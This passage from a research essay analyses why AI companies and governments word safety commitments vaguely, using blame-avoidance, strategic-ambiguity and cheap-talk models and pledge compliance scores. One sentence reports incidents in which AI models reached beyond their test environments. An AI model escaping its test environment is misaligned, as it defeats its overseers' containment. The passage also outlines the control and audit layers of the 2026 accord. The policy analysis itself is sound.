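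A company that leaves an adjective undefined in a safety commitment has an advantage when critics dispute whether it kept that commitment. For example, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" in its Frontier Governance Framework. After an incident, critics would have to argue about which mitigations were appropriate for a model that OpenAI's staff know much better than they do.

The competitor clause is the only one of the six that mainly protects a company against a charge of negligence. To call a company negligent, a critic needs a standard of proper care, and the clause offers one: what rivals do. When Google DeepMind counts rivals' weaker safeguards toward accepting a risk, it gives itself the defense that its own model added little to an existing danger. That defense is weak if all the rivals are careless. OpenAI's version gives up some of this protection because the company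 promises to publicly acknowledge any lowering of its safeguards. A company concerned only with avoiding blame would have little reason to make that promise.

A company that postpones choosing safeguards cannot be accused of leaving one out. Waiting may also be good engineering, since a developer can know more about which safeguards work once it has the model. But if the model turns out to be dangerous sooner than expected, critics can ask why the company had nothing ready.

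The street experiment is most relevant to frameworks that don't name a decision-maker. An earlier version of Google DeepMind's framework named three councils, so an employee or journalist could ask whether each had reviewed a safety case. The current version refers to an "appropriate governance function", which leaves outsiders in about the same position as the participants who had no information. Those participants blamed the politicians 5 points less than participants who knew that politicians were in charge, and about as much as those who had read about delegation.

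But leaving out the name protects the company's managers more than the company. The public will blame Google no matter which committee signed the form. Google might be safer from blame with a named officer it could fire after a disaster, which is Weaver's scapegoat strategy. Blame avoidance can therefore predict a named official if the company is trying to escape blame, or an unnamed one if its managers are. The managers who approve a framework may well be among the people it would name.

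A company's right to revise its safety framework doesn't excuse a breach that happened before the revision. The revision can make the breach less visible, though, because readers of the current version won't see the old promise. Similarly, a reader who saw only xAI's final framework would not know about the capability thresholds in its draft.

### A simple model of the choice between exact and vague wording

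A small model makes the trade-off easier to follow. Its numbers are invented for illustration and don't estimate any real company's costs. Suppose a company compares an exact and a vague version of the same promise:

> Value of a wording = credit − (chance of a miss × chance that someone can prove the miss × loss) − any cost imposed on the wording itself

Credit is the goodwill the company gains by making the promise. A miss is a failure to do what a reasonable reader would take the promise to require. The loss is what the company loses in fines, customers, staff or reputation when a miss is proven.

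Suppose a company has a 20% chance of missing a commitment and loses 100 if outsiders prove the miss. An exact commitment brings the company a credit of 10, but outsiders can prove a miss 90% of the time. A vague one brings a credit of only 7, but outsiders can prove a miss just 20% of the time.

| Case | Exact wording | Vague wording |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of 100 | 10 − (0.2 × 0.9 × 100) = −8 | 7 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 100) = 3 |
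| Loss of 200 | 10 − (0.2 × 0.9 × 200) = −26 | 7 − (0.2 × 0.2 × 200) = −1 |
| Loss of 100, with a charge of 15 on vague wording | −8 | 3 − 15 = −12 |

In the basic case, the company chooses the vague version. Doubling the loss from a broken promise widens that version's advantage from 11 points to 25. Raising the penalty for broken safety promises without addressing how companies word them therefore gives companies a stronger reason to be vague.

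But a larger loss may also make the company more careful. If doubling the loss leads it to halve its chance of a miss, the values return to −8 for exact wording and 3 for vague wording. The company still prefers vague wording, but it misses half as often, which may matter more to the public than the wording does. Exact wording gives the company a much stronger reason to take that care, because with a loss of 100, each miss lowers the value to the company by an average of 90 under exact wording and only 20 under vague wording.

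A penalty for vague wording works differently, because it applies whether or not the company misses its commitment. A regulator might reject a framework that lacks numerical thresholds, or a large customer might refuse to buy from a company without them. To make the company choose exact wording, the penalty must exceed the difference in value between the two versions, so a penalty of 15 is enough when the loss is 100 but not when it is 200. With a loss of 200, the vague version is worth −16 after the penalty and the exact version −26, so the company stays vague. A government that raises penalties for breaches may therefore also have to increase the pressure for precise wording.

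In the model, a company would sometimes choose exact wording without any pressure. Exact wording earns 3 more points of credit but adds 0.14 times the loss to expected blame. The company therefore prefers it when the loss is below about 21 or, if the loss stays at 100, when the chance of a miss is below about 4%. We should expect precise promises where companies are nearly certain to keep them or where breaking them would do them little harm.

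xAI's limit on how often a model may lie could be such a case. The limit was lax, and exceeding it carried no penalty. Since xAI released a model that exceeded it a week later, the lack of a penalty is the better explanation of the two.

With a loss of 200, both versions have negative values, so a company free to choose would publish nothing. SB 53 requires large developers in California to publish a framework, but they can still choose the vague version, which loses only 1 point. Hood's *What happens when transparency meets blame-avoidance?* (2007) argues more generally that a push for openness can have no effect, produce side effects, or even backfire when officials want to avoid blame.

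The model's weakest assumption is that a proven miss brings the same penalty under vague and exact wording. After a disaster, people might see vague wording as a sign of bad faith and punish the company more. In the basic case, though, the penalty for a proven miss under vague wording would have to be 375, nearly four times the penalty under exact wording, for the company to be indifferent between the two. The model also leaves out blame for negligence, which a company can face whatever it promised.

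### Whether the theory applies to companies

Weaver's theory concerns politicians who face voters. An AI company instead faces audiences that differ in what they know and in how they can damage it.

Staff see more than anyone outside, so vague public wording hides little from them, and they can resign or talk to the press. Customers mostly judge the product, but businesses that build on a model have more reason to read the framework because, as Stelling and colleagues note, they may inherit operational or legal risks from the developer. Investors want to know how exposed the company is to losses, but they also profit if it releases a strong model early, so a clear promise to pause could worry them more than a vague one. Regulators and courts can compel a company to produce evidence, which raises the chance of proving that it missed a commitment.

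None of the experiments above tested these audiences, and negativity bias may not be equally strong in all of them. An investor hoping for very large gains might care more about a successful release than about a broken safety promise.

Courts and regulators penalize companies for breaking promises but don't reward them for keeping them. California, for example, can fine a developer for violating its own framework but offers no matching reward for compliance. A company therefore has reason to avoid blame by promising less, or by wording its promises less precisely, even if its lawyers have no negativity bias.

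There is also some evidence of blame avoidance in organizations that don't face elections. Hood and Rothstein (2001), in *Risk regulation under pressure*, studied six UK systems for regulating risks and found that only half had come under substantial pressure to be more open. Those under pressure responded in different ways, and the overall pattern fitted a mixture of two explanations, that organizations follow their own internal logic and that they respond in stages, with an emphasis on preventing blame. This supports extending the theory beyond politicians, but blame prevention explained only part of their responses, and public regulatory systems, unlike companies, don't lose customers to a faster rival.

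According to Stelling and colleagues, research suggests that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. This suggests that the loss in the model is above zero for AI companies in at least some cases, but it doesn't indicate how large the loss is.

### Whether the text of a framework reveals a motive

Readers can't tell from the words "as appropriate" whether a company's lawyers feared a lawsuit, its scientists didn't know which safeguard would work, or its executives wanted freedom to match a rival. In *AI Safety Rhetoric*, Kim (2026) proposes setting aside the company's intentions and sincerity and asking whether its public statements later become rules that bind it. The practical test is how easily people can work out who was responsible after something goes wrong. Kim adds that even loose public promises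 have some value, since nobody can later invoke a commitment that a company never made.

This approach makes sense for a regulator, who has to decide what wording to accept and doesn't need to know why a company prefers something else. It can't settle whether blame avoidance explains the wording, because that is a claim about motive. The text can show that a clause makes the company harder to blame, but we would need drafts, lawyers' comments, minutes, or testimony from the people involved to show that the company wrote it for that reason. The timing of a change helps a little, as with xAI's thresholds, but it is compatible with other motives.

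Researchers who study governments have the same difficulty, because anticipatory blame avoidance happens quietly and leaves no scandal to investigate when it succeeds. They can work backward from an arrangement to the decisions that created it, or compare policy areas where the risk of blame differs. The second method can be done with public documents alone, and it suits safety frameworks because each one covers several kinds of risk.

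### What would count against the theory

If companies write to avoid blame, their wording should be vaguest where they are likely to miss a commitment and outsiders could prove it. If the cause is immature science, the vaguest wording should appear where nobody knows how to measure the risk. The framework scores give some support to both explanations, since immature science can account for the weak provisions on risk analysis but hardly for the weak ones on governance. The weak governance provisions aren't decisive evidence of blame avoidance, because companies may also be reluctant to commit to internal auditors and risk officers who cost money and slow down releases.

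Comparing a company's public and internal rules would be more informative. If its private instructions to engineers were as vague as its framework, blame avoidance would be a poor explanation, because engineers need to know what to do and vague instructions would hurt the company for no benefit. Exact private rules alongside a vague public framework would support the theory. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alarms is more exact than its framework, but OpenAI published the rule, which gave critics a precise standard to use against the company.

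Voluntary changes that make a company easier to accuse also count against the blame avoidance theory. Google DeepMind made such a change when it removed "for example" from its conditions for accepting a risk, though it loosened other passages in the same revision and may have been influenced by legal deadlines. If companies often tightened the wording of commitments they might well miss, without legal pressure to do so, that would be hard to explain as blame avoidance.

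The theory would also fail if vague wording did not protect companies from blame. Researchers could test this directly by showing people the same safety failure after an exact promise and after a vague one, and measuring how much they blame the company. The study should include people with technical or legal training as well as the general public, and some participants should have to judge for themselves whether the company had failed.

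The theory could become impossible to refute, because its supporters can explain vague wording as a way to escape blame and exact wording as a way to claim that the company followed the rules. To test it, they have to state in advance which wording they expect. Under the model's assumptions, a company should choose exact wording when it is very likely to comply, when a proven miss would do it little harm, or when vague wording carries its own penalty. The clearest evidence against the theory would be a company that set itself a precise limit it might well exceed, knowing that a breach would do it serious harm and that nobody had pressed it to be precise.

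## Strategic ambiguity: what vague wording gains with divided audiences

A company may prefer vague wording even if it expects to keep its promises and does not fear blame. Its investors, staff, regulators and customers want different things from a safety framework, and vague wording can satisfy all of them when any precise wording would disappoint some. Researchers call the deliberate use of such wording strategic ambiguity.

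The idea of strategic ambiguity comes from the study of organizations. In a 1984 article, the communication scholar Eric Eisenberg argued that people in organizations often have conflicting goals and can communicate effectively without being clear. Most teachers and consultants in the field had treated clarity as the goal. People who disagree can support the same abstract statement while each understands it differently, which Eisenberg called "unified diversity". Vague wording also lets an organization change what it does without visibly going back on what it said. Ambiguity also amplifies what listeners already think of a speaker. People who trust a manager interpret an unclear statement generously, and if one interpretation is embarrassing, the manager can later deny having meant it. This helps people in privileged positions keep those positions.

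Suppose a company promises not to release models with "unacceptable" risks. An employee who expects a catastrophe and a colleague who thinks the fears are overblown can both endorse that promise, and the company can later accept more risk without breaking it. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) describe strategic ambiguity as ambiguity in communicating goals, but a safety framework also contains operating instructions. An engineer who has to decide whether to stop a training run needs to know what "unacceptable" means.

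### Why candidates run on vague platforms

Political scientists have developed the theory furthest for election candidates, who also have to please people who disagree with each other. *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (Shepsle, 1972) treats a vague platform as a lottery over exact policies, which can attract voters who like taking risks.

The same reasoning applies to a safety framework. Suppose an employee values a strict pause rule at 10, no rule at 0, and a mild compromise at only 3, because she thinks mild rules prevent few disasters. If she thinks a vague promise is equally likely to turn out strict or empty, she values it at 5 and prefers it to the compromise. An investor who values no rule at 10, a strict rule at 0, and the compromise at 3 would make the same choice. But if both valued the compromise at 7, both would prefer it to the vague promise.

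Page (1976), in *The Theory of Political Ambiguity*, objected that the lottery theory makes weak predictions. The theory also needs voters who like risk, and researchers usually assume that voters dislike it. But optimism can also make a vague promise attractive. If the employee and the investor each think there is a 75% chance that the promise will go their way, each values it at 7.5, more than even the better compromise. They can't both be right about the odds, but they may not find out for years.

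Alesina and Cukierman (1990), in *The Politics of Ambiguity*, gave a reason for vagueness that can hold even when voters dislike risk. In their model, a politician wants to win re-election but also to carry out less popular policies. If voters could work out the politician's real preferences, they would hold the politician to a known position, so the politician often gains by keeping them unsure. An AI company that wants to look cautious and also release models quickly has a similar problem, because publishing the exact level of risk it accepts would reveal how it trades safety against speed.

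Some evidence suggests that divided audiences lead to vaguer texts. *Strategic Ambiguity of Party Positions in Multiparty Competition* (Bräuninger and Giger, 2018) compared party platforms in 14 Western European democracies with opinion surveys. Platforms were vaguer when the general public and a party's core supporters wanted different things. This is a correlation, but the theory predicts it.

### Whether voters punish vagueness

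Tomz and Van Houweling (2009), in *The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity*, tested directly how candidate ambiguity affects voters. In August 2007 they asked 1,001 US adults where they stood on a seven-point scale, from a large increase in government services to a large decrease. Each participant then chose between a candidate with one exact position and one whose position covered three of the seven points, such as "increase services" with no amount given. Half the participants saw candidates labeled only with letters, and the other half saw a Democrat and a Republican.

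Overall, participants chose the vague candidate about as often as the exact one. To isolate the effect of vagueness, the researchers also showed people the same match-ups with the vague candidate replaced by one who took an exact position at the midpoint of the vague candidate's range. Being vague gained a candidate 0.8 percentage points without party labels, which could easily be chance, and 2.1 points with them.

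When candidates had party labels, vagueness raised support among members of their own party by 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 9) and had no net effect on members of the other party. When asked to guess where a vague candidate stood, people placed their own party's candidate 0.32 scale points closer to themselves than the midpoint. They placed the other party's candidate 0.11 points further away than the midpoint, which was not statistically significant. This supports only half of Eisenberg's claim about amplification, since trust made people's readings more generous but distrust didn't clearly make them more hostile.

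Vagueness did less well in one of the experiment's comparisons. In some match-ups, the exact candidate's position was at the center of the vague candidate's range, so without party labels the only real difference was precision. Only 32% of participants then chose the vague candidate. Tomz and Van Houweling suggest that the direct contrast may have sounded like a criticism of vagueness. With party labels, 50% chose the vague candidate.

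That comparison most closely resembles what happens when a company revises its framework. Readers who see a vague commitment next to the exact one it replaced might well prefer the old one, but they have nothing to compare it with if they see only the vague version. Companies may therefore find it easier to start with vague wording than to switch to it later.

Vagueness also looks less helpful in results for real politicians. Simas's *Medicare for All, Some, or None?* reports a survey experiment on Kamala Harris's unclear position on healthcare before the 2020 US election. The ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two leading Democratic rivals, and among some participants it hurt her against Elizabeth Warren.

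### Four audiences reading one framework

Microsoft promises to pause if it identifies "a risk we cannot sufficiently mitigate". Different audiences could each find something to like in that sentence, though nobody has surveyed how they read it.

| Audience | What it might want | How it can read the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | No automatic halt to a profitable product | Management will nearly always find a mitigation |
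| Safety-minded staff | A halt at a fixed level of danger | People who understand the danger will identify the risk in time |
| Regulators | A duty they can check | The company accepts that it may have to stop |
| Business customers | No sudden loss of a model they depend on | A pause would be a last resort |

An exact threshold would rule out some of these readings. Investors and customers would worry about interruptions if it were low, and safety-minded staff would object if it were high. The earlier wording model assumed that an exact promise earns a company more goodwill than a vague one. With divided audiences, the vague promise may earn more in total. The company would then choose it even if nobody could ever prove that an exact promise had been broken.

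Staff who joined a company because of its reputation for safety are probably the closest equivalent to voters reading their own party's platform. But the experiment's participants chose once, with almost no other information, whereas staff spend years watching what the company does. Vague wording probably works longest on customers and investors, who see less than staff and, unlike regulators, can't demand explanations.

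Vague wording can also hide that one audience will lose. *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* describes a laboratory experiment in which candidates often chose ambiguous platforms and won notable support with them. In the underlying model, non-centrist candidates who win this way always carry out policies that the majority opposes. Similarly, staff and investors might both be content with a promise to pause until a dangerous AI model forces the company to choose between them.

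### Why exact safety claims may not be credible

Vagueness can also arise because readers wouldn't believe anything more exact. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled what economists call cheap talk, in which a well-informed sender can say anything without direct penalty but can't prove that it is true.

Suppose a company knows its own safety level, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Its audience wants to estimate that level correctly, but the company wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by an amount b. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the audience's estimate and the one that side wants.

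If the audience believed exact claims, a company whose true value is 0.50 would claim 0.50 + b, the estimate it wants the audience to hold. The audience knows this, so exact claims can't be credible. Broad categories can be credible because a company could exaggerate only by claiming a higher category, which may raise the audience's estimate more than the company wants.

Call three neighboring category boundaries L, C and H. An audience that hears "between L and C" estimates the midpoint, (L + C)/2, and one that hears "between C and H" estimates (C + H)/2. A company exactly at C must be indifferent between the two messages, or companies just beside the boundary would switch categories. It wants an estimate of C + b, so that value must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

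> C + b = ½ × [(L + C)/2 + (C + H)/2]
>
> which simplifies to H − C = (C − L) + 4b

Each category must therefore be wider than the one below it by 4b, and together they must fill the range from 0 to 1.

With b = 1/20, each category is 0.2 wider than the last. If the lowest has width x, three categories give x + (x + 0.2) + (x + 0.4) = 1, so x is about 0.13 and the boundaries are near 0.13 and 0.47. A fourth category wouldn't fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. With b = 1/5, each category is 0.8 wider than the last, so only two fit, with a boundary at 0.1. With b = 1/4, a second category would have to be 1 wider than the first, which leaves no room for the first.

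| How much safer the company wants to seem (b) | Most messages possible | Audience's estimate after each message | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 3 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 81% |
| 1/5 | 2 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 27% |
| 1/4 or more | 1 | 0.50 | None |

The last column measures uncertainty by the audience's average squared error, using a formula from Jiang's (2025) lecture slides on company disclosure, *Module 4*. The table shows the best cases. There is always another equilibrium in which the audience ignores every message (Wolitzky 2024, *Lecture 4*).

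In this model, admissions are more informative than reassurances. When b is 1/5, a company can credibly say only whether it is in the bottom tenth. The company doesn't benefit from this vagueness either. Jiang shows that both sides do better on average with more categories, so the company would gain if it could prove its claims.

The model covers reports of private information, such as a company's statement that an AI system's remaining risk is low when only the company's staff have seen the tests. It doesn't cover claims that outsiders can check, such as a score on a public benchmark. It also doesn't cover promises, such as a commitment to pause, because they concern what the company will do later, and in the model only the audience acts after the message. The model may therefore help explain vague wording in risk reports, but not in pause commitments.

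A company with two audiences may be able to report more precisely in public than in private. Jiang cites a 1994 paper by Gigler in which a manager wants investors to hear good news and competitors to hear bad news. An AI company might want investors to overestimate how capable its model is and regulators to underestimate it. As an invented example, suppose it wants investors' estimate to be 0.25 too high and regulators' estimate 0.15 too low, and cares equally about both. In private, it could tell investors nothing credible and could send regulators at most two distinct credible messages. In a public statement that both audiences believe equally, the two aims partly cancel, leaving an average exaggeration of 0.05, so the company could send three.

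### Where the predictions differ from blame avoidance

Strategic ambiguity predicts that a company's wording will be vaguest where its audiences disagree most, while blame avoidance predicts that it will be vaguest where the company is likely to miss a commitment in a way others could prove. Some commitments distinguish between these explanations better than others.

| Commitment | Do audiences disagree? | Is a provable miss likely? | Strategic ambiguity predicts | Blame avoidance predicts |
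|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause at a danger threshold | Yes | Yes | Vague | Vague |
| Prevent theft of the model | Hardly | Yes | Exact | Vague |
| Never publish the model's weights | Yes | No | Vague | Exact |
| Publish a report every year | Hardly | No | Exact | Exact |

Strategic ambiguity and blame avoidance both predict vague wording in pause commitments, because these commitments divide audiences and are hard to keep. Vague wording in them is therefore poor evidence for one explanation over the other. Both explanations also involve deniability, since a company can use the same loose phrase to reassure two audiences now and defend itself later.

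Theft is a better test, because investors, staff, regulators and customers all want the company to prevent it. Stelling and colleagues found relatively specific provisions against theft. That finding therefore fits strategic ambiguity, but it fits the lack-of-knowledge explanation just as well.

Private explanations would be better evidence of whether a company is using strategic ambiguity or only avoiding blame. A company using strategic ambiguity might tell investors that a pause is very unlikely and tell staff that the promise is serious. A company worried only about blame would have no particular reason to give them different accounts.

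Research on courts shows how the two motives can combine. Judges sometimes write vague opinions even though these are less likely to be carried out than clear ones. Staton and Vanberg (2008), in *The Value of Vagueness*, argue that vagueness helps judges manage their uncertainty about how a policy will turn out and hides likely defiance from the public. If a government ignores a clear ruling, the public can see that the court was powerless. But when a court writes a vague ruling, it gives up one of its main ways of pressing the government to comply.

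A company's safety team may face the same choice when it drafts a framework. If the team expects executives to override a firm rule, it might write a vaguer one to avoid a public defeat, even if no executive has asked for it. The team would then have no clear text to cite when it wants a release delayed.

### When vague wording also serves the public

The best defense of vague wording is that companies write their frameworks before they know much about the models the frameworks will cover, so an exact rule can quickly go out of date. Suppose Google had promised a new risk assessment after every 20-point gain on ARC-AGI-2. Once Deep Think scored 84.6%, no later model could have triggered the rule, however dangerous it was, because scores stop at 100%. The phrase "material increase in performance" at least still applies.

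*Electoral ambiguity and political representation* (Kartik, Van Weelden and Wolton, 2017) models a politician who learns something relevant only after the election. Voters therefore benefit from a platform that leaves room to adapt, but they should limit that room when the politician doesn't share their aims. The winning platform is generally vaguer than would be best for voters. If this carries over to AI companies, some vagueness in their safety commitments is useful to the public, but companies will tend to choose too much of it.

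Contract theory offers another defense of vague wording. Bernheim and Whinston (1998), in *Incomplete Contracts and Strategic Ambiguity*, show that when a court can't verify some parts of a party's performance, it is often best to leave other parts unspecified, even if a court could verify them. Rasmusen explains that a party otherwise open to exploitation can use what the contract leaves out as a threat. For example, a company that hires an outside tester may be unable to prove in court that the tester was careless. The tester has little reason to take care if the contract guarantees future work, but if the contract leaves future work open, the company can threaten to hire another tester.

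This argument supports giving discretion to the party that can't verify the other's work. In a safety framework that party is the public, but the company usually has the discretion. Bernheim and Whinston's reasoning therefore supports letting a regulator keep its responses open more than it supports letting a company keep its duties vague.

Immature science is a good reason for vagueness in only some parts of a commitment. A company could leave the threshold open for now, but name the officer who will judge each model and promise to publish that officer's reasons within 30 days. The company would keep the flexibility to learn, and outsiders would have something to check.

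Vague terms can also become more exact as people apply them. In *Optimally Vague Contracts and the Law*, Gennaioli and Ponzetto find that the best contract can be vague even when courts are very imperfect. They also find that vague clauses have a wider benefit, because disputes over them create precedents that allow later contracts to be more complete. A voluntary framework has no court to create those precedents. In the dispute over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, nobody had the authority to issue a ruling that other companies could write into their own frameworks.

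## Government pledges on AI safety, from Bletchley to the 2026 White House accord

Governments could make safety promises more precise by refusing to endorse vague ones. Since 2023 they have negotiated several sets of promises with AI companies and with each other, but most are at least as vague as the companies' own frameworks.

### How negotiation produces vague wording

Everyone who signs a voluntary pledge has to agree to all of it, so each signatory can insist on removing what it dislikes. This alone should produce weak promises rather than vague ones. Suppose five companies are negotiating how quickly to report a dangerous incident, and the shortest deadlines they would accept are 1, 3, 7, 14 and 30 days. They could all sign an exact promise to report within 30 days. But if the government hosting the talks doesn't want to announce that a month is acceptable, and the slowest company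 won't accept a shorter deadline, they can all agree to "promptly" instead. The companies that signed the 2026 White House accord promised processes to resolve issues promptly, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026).

If one of five companies can't meet a 14-day deadline, a summit host could keep the deadline by leaving that company out, but it would then have only four signatures to announce. Vague wording doesn't always get everyone to sign either. About 60 countries signed the statement from the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance, so vagueness was part of the reason it didn't sign.

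A fixed date adds to the pressure. If negotiators can't agree on a number before the leaders arrive, they can drop the clause or replace the number with an adjective. The 2026 accord came together especially fast. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, began thinking about it at a state dinner the week before the signing. He then drafted it himself, according to reports cited in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). A week was enough time to agree that each company should have an auditor, but hardly enough to settle what the auditor should measure. If those reports are right, a signatory wrote the draft, so the accord's looseness didn't come from companies watering down a strict government version.

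A loose pledge also lets a government claim credit while leaving responsibility with the companies. Trump compared the accord to a constitution and said, "I signed it as president," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety thanks to Trump's leadership, Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. This resembles delegation, which Hood describes as an agency strategy. Delegation may not protect Trump very well, since it lowered blame by only a few points in the English street experiment and he signed the accord himself.

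Legal limits can explain why the White House texts contain no penalty, without any appeal to blame avoidance. A US president generally can't fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise unless a law allows it, and Duball reports that Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation, which Trump opposes. But a government doesn't need a new law to ask for a date, a number or a published audit.

### Whether wording matters when a pledge isn't binding

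Exact wording can matter even when nobody can enforce a pledge, and the best evidence for this comes from human rights. Negotiators usually save vague wording for the provisions that countries resist most, so when countries neglect those provisions, it is hard to tell whether the cause is the wording or the resistance. Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, avoided this problem by studying the Paris Principles, a 1991 set of standards for national human rights bodies. The bodies' own representatives did most of the drafting, so states had almost no opportunity to dilute the controversial parts.

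Linos and Pegram recorded which of 22 institutional safeguards the human rights bodies in 107 countries had, and compared this with how firmly the Principles called for each safeguard. They found that differences in wording can greatly affect what states do, even when the whole agreement is formally non-binding.

The result may not fully apply to AI companies. An international committee of human rights bodies accredits its peers against the Paris Principles, and exact provisions are easier to grade than vague ones. No official body grades AI companies on their pledges, so exact wording might have less effect.

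Other research on treaties is more favorable to flexibility. In *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001) expect states to want more flexible agreements when they are uncertain about the future, as they certainly are with AI. But their idea of flexibility includes escape clauses and planned renegotiation, which drafters can word exactly. For instance, a pledge that expires after a year can still contain numbers.

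### Six texts and the six-part test

The table shows how the main texts do on five of the six parts of the test for a checkable commitment. It leaves out the sixth, the penalty, because none of the texts has one.

| Text | Who acts | What they promise | Trigger | Deadline | Who verifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Each company | Eight commitments, from bug bounties to "empowering" safety teams | A model more powerful than the current frontier | None for completion | Nobody |
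| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Governments | To cooperate on understanding and managing AI risks | None | None | Nobody |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Each company | To publish a safety framework and stay within its thresholds | Thresholds the company sets | February 2025, for publication only | Nobody named |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | Governments | To pursue broad priorities such as inclusive and trustworthy AI | None | None | Nobody |
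| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | Governments | To support voluntary measures and suitable policies | None | None | Nobody |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Each company, an internal team and a board committee | To run controls and audits | None | None at signing | An auditor the company hires |

The declarations between governments do worst, but the test is a little unfair to them because they are mostly statements of shared concern, not promises about how anyone will handle a particular model. At Bletchley, governments encouraged AI developers to provide "context-appropriate transparency and accountability", which leaves each developer to decide what the context calls for. But the summit also had a concrete result, an international scientific report on AI safety that experts published in January 2025.

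Later summits moved away from safety. The Bletchley Declaration, which had 28 signatories, focused heavily on safety, according to the news site MeriTalk. The New Delhi text instead stresses "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation. MeriTalk adds that this framing fits the Trump administration's positions.

The Seoul commitments come closest to being checkable. Sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme, they promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. According to a footnote, it "should be possible to assess" whether a model has breached a threshold.

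The Seoul text also gives the companies several ways to avoid firm obligations. Each company chooses its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. It can withhold information if publishing it would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. It promises to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing its models, so it could keep that promise by announcing that none are. The text is better on revisions, because a company that changes its approach has to say so publicly and give reasons.

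Exact wording doesn't help outsiders if they can't read it. In August 2026 the White House met with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies to end confusion over how the government would regulate frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not make its rulebook public.

### What companies did after signing in 2023

Wang and colleagues provide the only detailed scores for any of these pledges. They used 30 yes-or-no indicators to score the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 White House commitments by July 2024, when Apple joined. A company earned a point if its own public documents through the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item separately and settled disagreements with their co-authors.

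The companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. A zero on an indicator means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish information, so some companies may have kept promises without documenting it publicly.

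The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract but 22.9% in their results. The lower figure must be right, because no company met all three indicators, and even if the other five had each met two, the average would be only 20.8%. Some of the zeros are less damning than they look, because several signatories mostly don't develop models, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. The second-lowest average that Wang and colleagues single out was 34.4%, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy is harder to justify there, because a reward only works if people know about it.

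Wang and colleagues didn't test whether companies kept precise promises more often than vague ones, but some of their item-level results allow a rough comparison. The classification in the middle column below is a judgment about wording and not part of their study.

| Promise | Wording | Companies credited, of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Join a forum for sharing information | Specific | 16 |
| Report what the model can do | Fairly specific | 16 |
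| Report inappropriate uses | Fairly specific | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | Fairly specific | 9 |
| Share information with governments | Fairly specific | 2 |
| Test for every risk the text names | Specific | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | Specific | 1 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Support initiatives that help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0 |

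Companies did badly on the vague promises in the table, but also on several specific ones. Cost and self-interest seem to explain the results better than wording does. Reporting what a model can do is good advertising. Every company got credit for joining a forum because all of them belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Testing for every listed risk and monitoring staff for insider threats are expensive and do little to sell a product.

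The table may understate the value of precision, because it covers only some of the indicators and the researchers scored vague promises generously. They credited Meta with protecting children because it had partnered with two child-safety organizations, but a stricter reader could have given Meta a zero, since encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Vague wording had a clearer effect on scoring. The two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, almost a quarter, and they cite ambiguous wording as a core reason. They had a written rubric and plenty of time, so a journalist or customer would probably find it harder to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

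The study also can't show how much the pledges changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, while the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. That would make sense if the White House had negotiated the text with those seven and they had mainly agreed to things they were already doing or planning. Their high scores would then partly reflect how closely the pledge matched those existing practices and plans.

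### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the term his administration now uses for AI. Microsoft and Amazon attended but didn't sign. The accord is two pages long, including the signatures (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It followed a series of incidents in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had reached beyond their test environments.

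Each company committed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls should also keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
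4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord addresses a gap, since seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored in 2025 received zero for internal audit. It also specifies who does what inside a company more clearly than many frameworks do.

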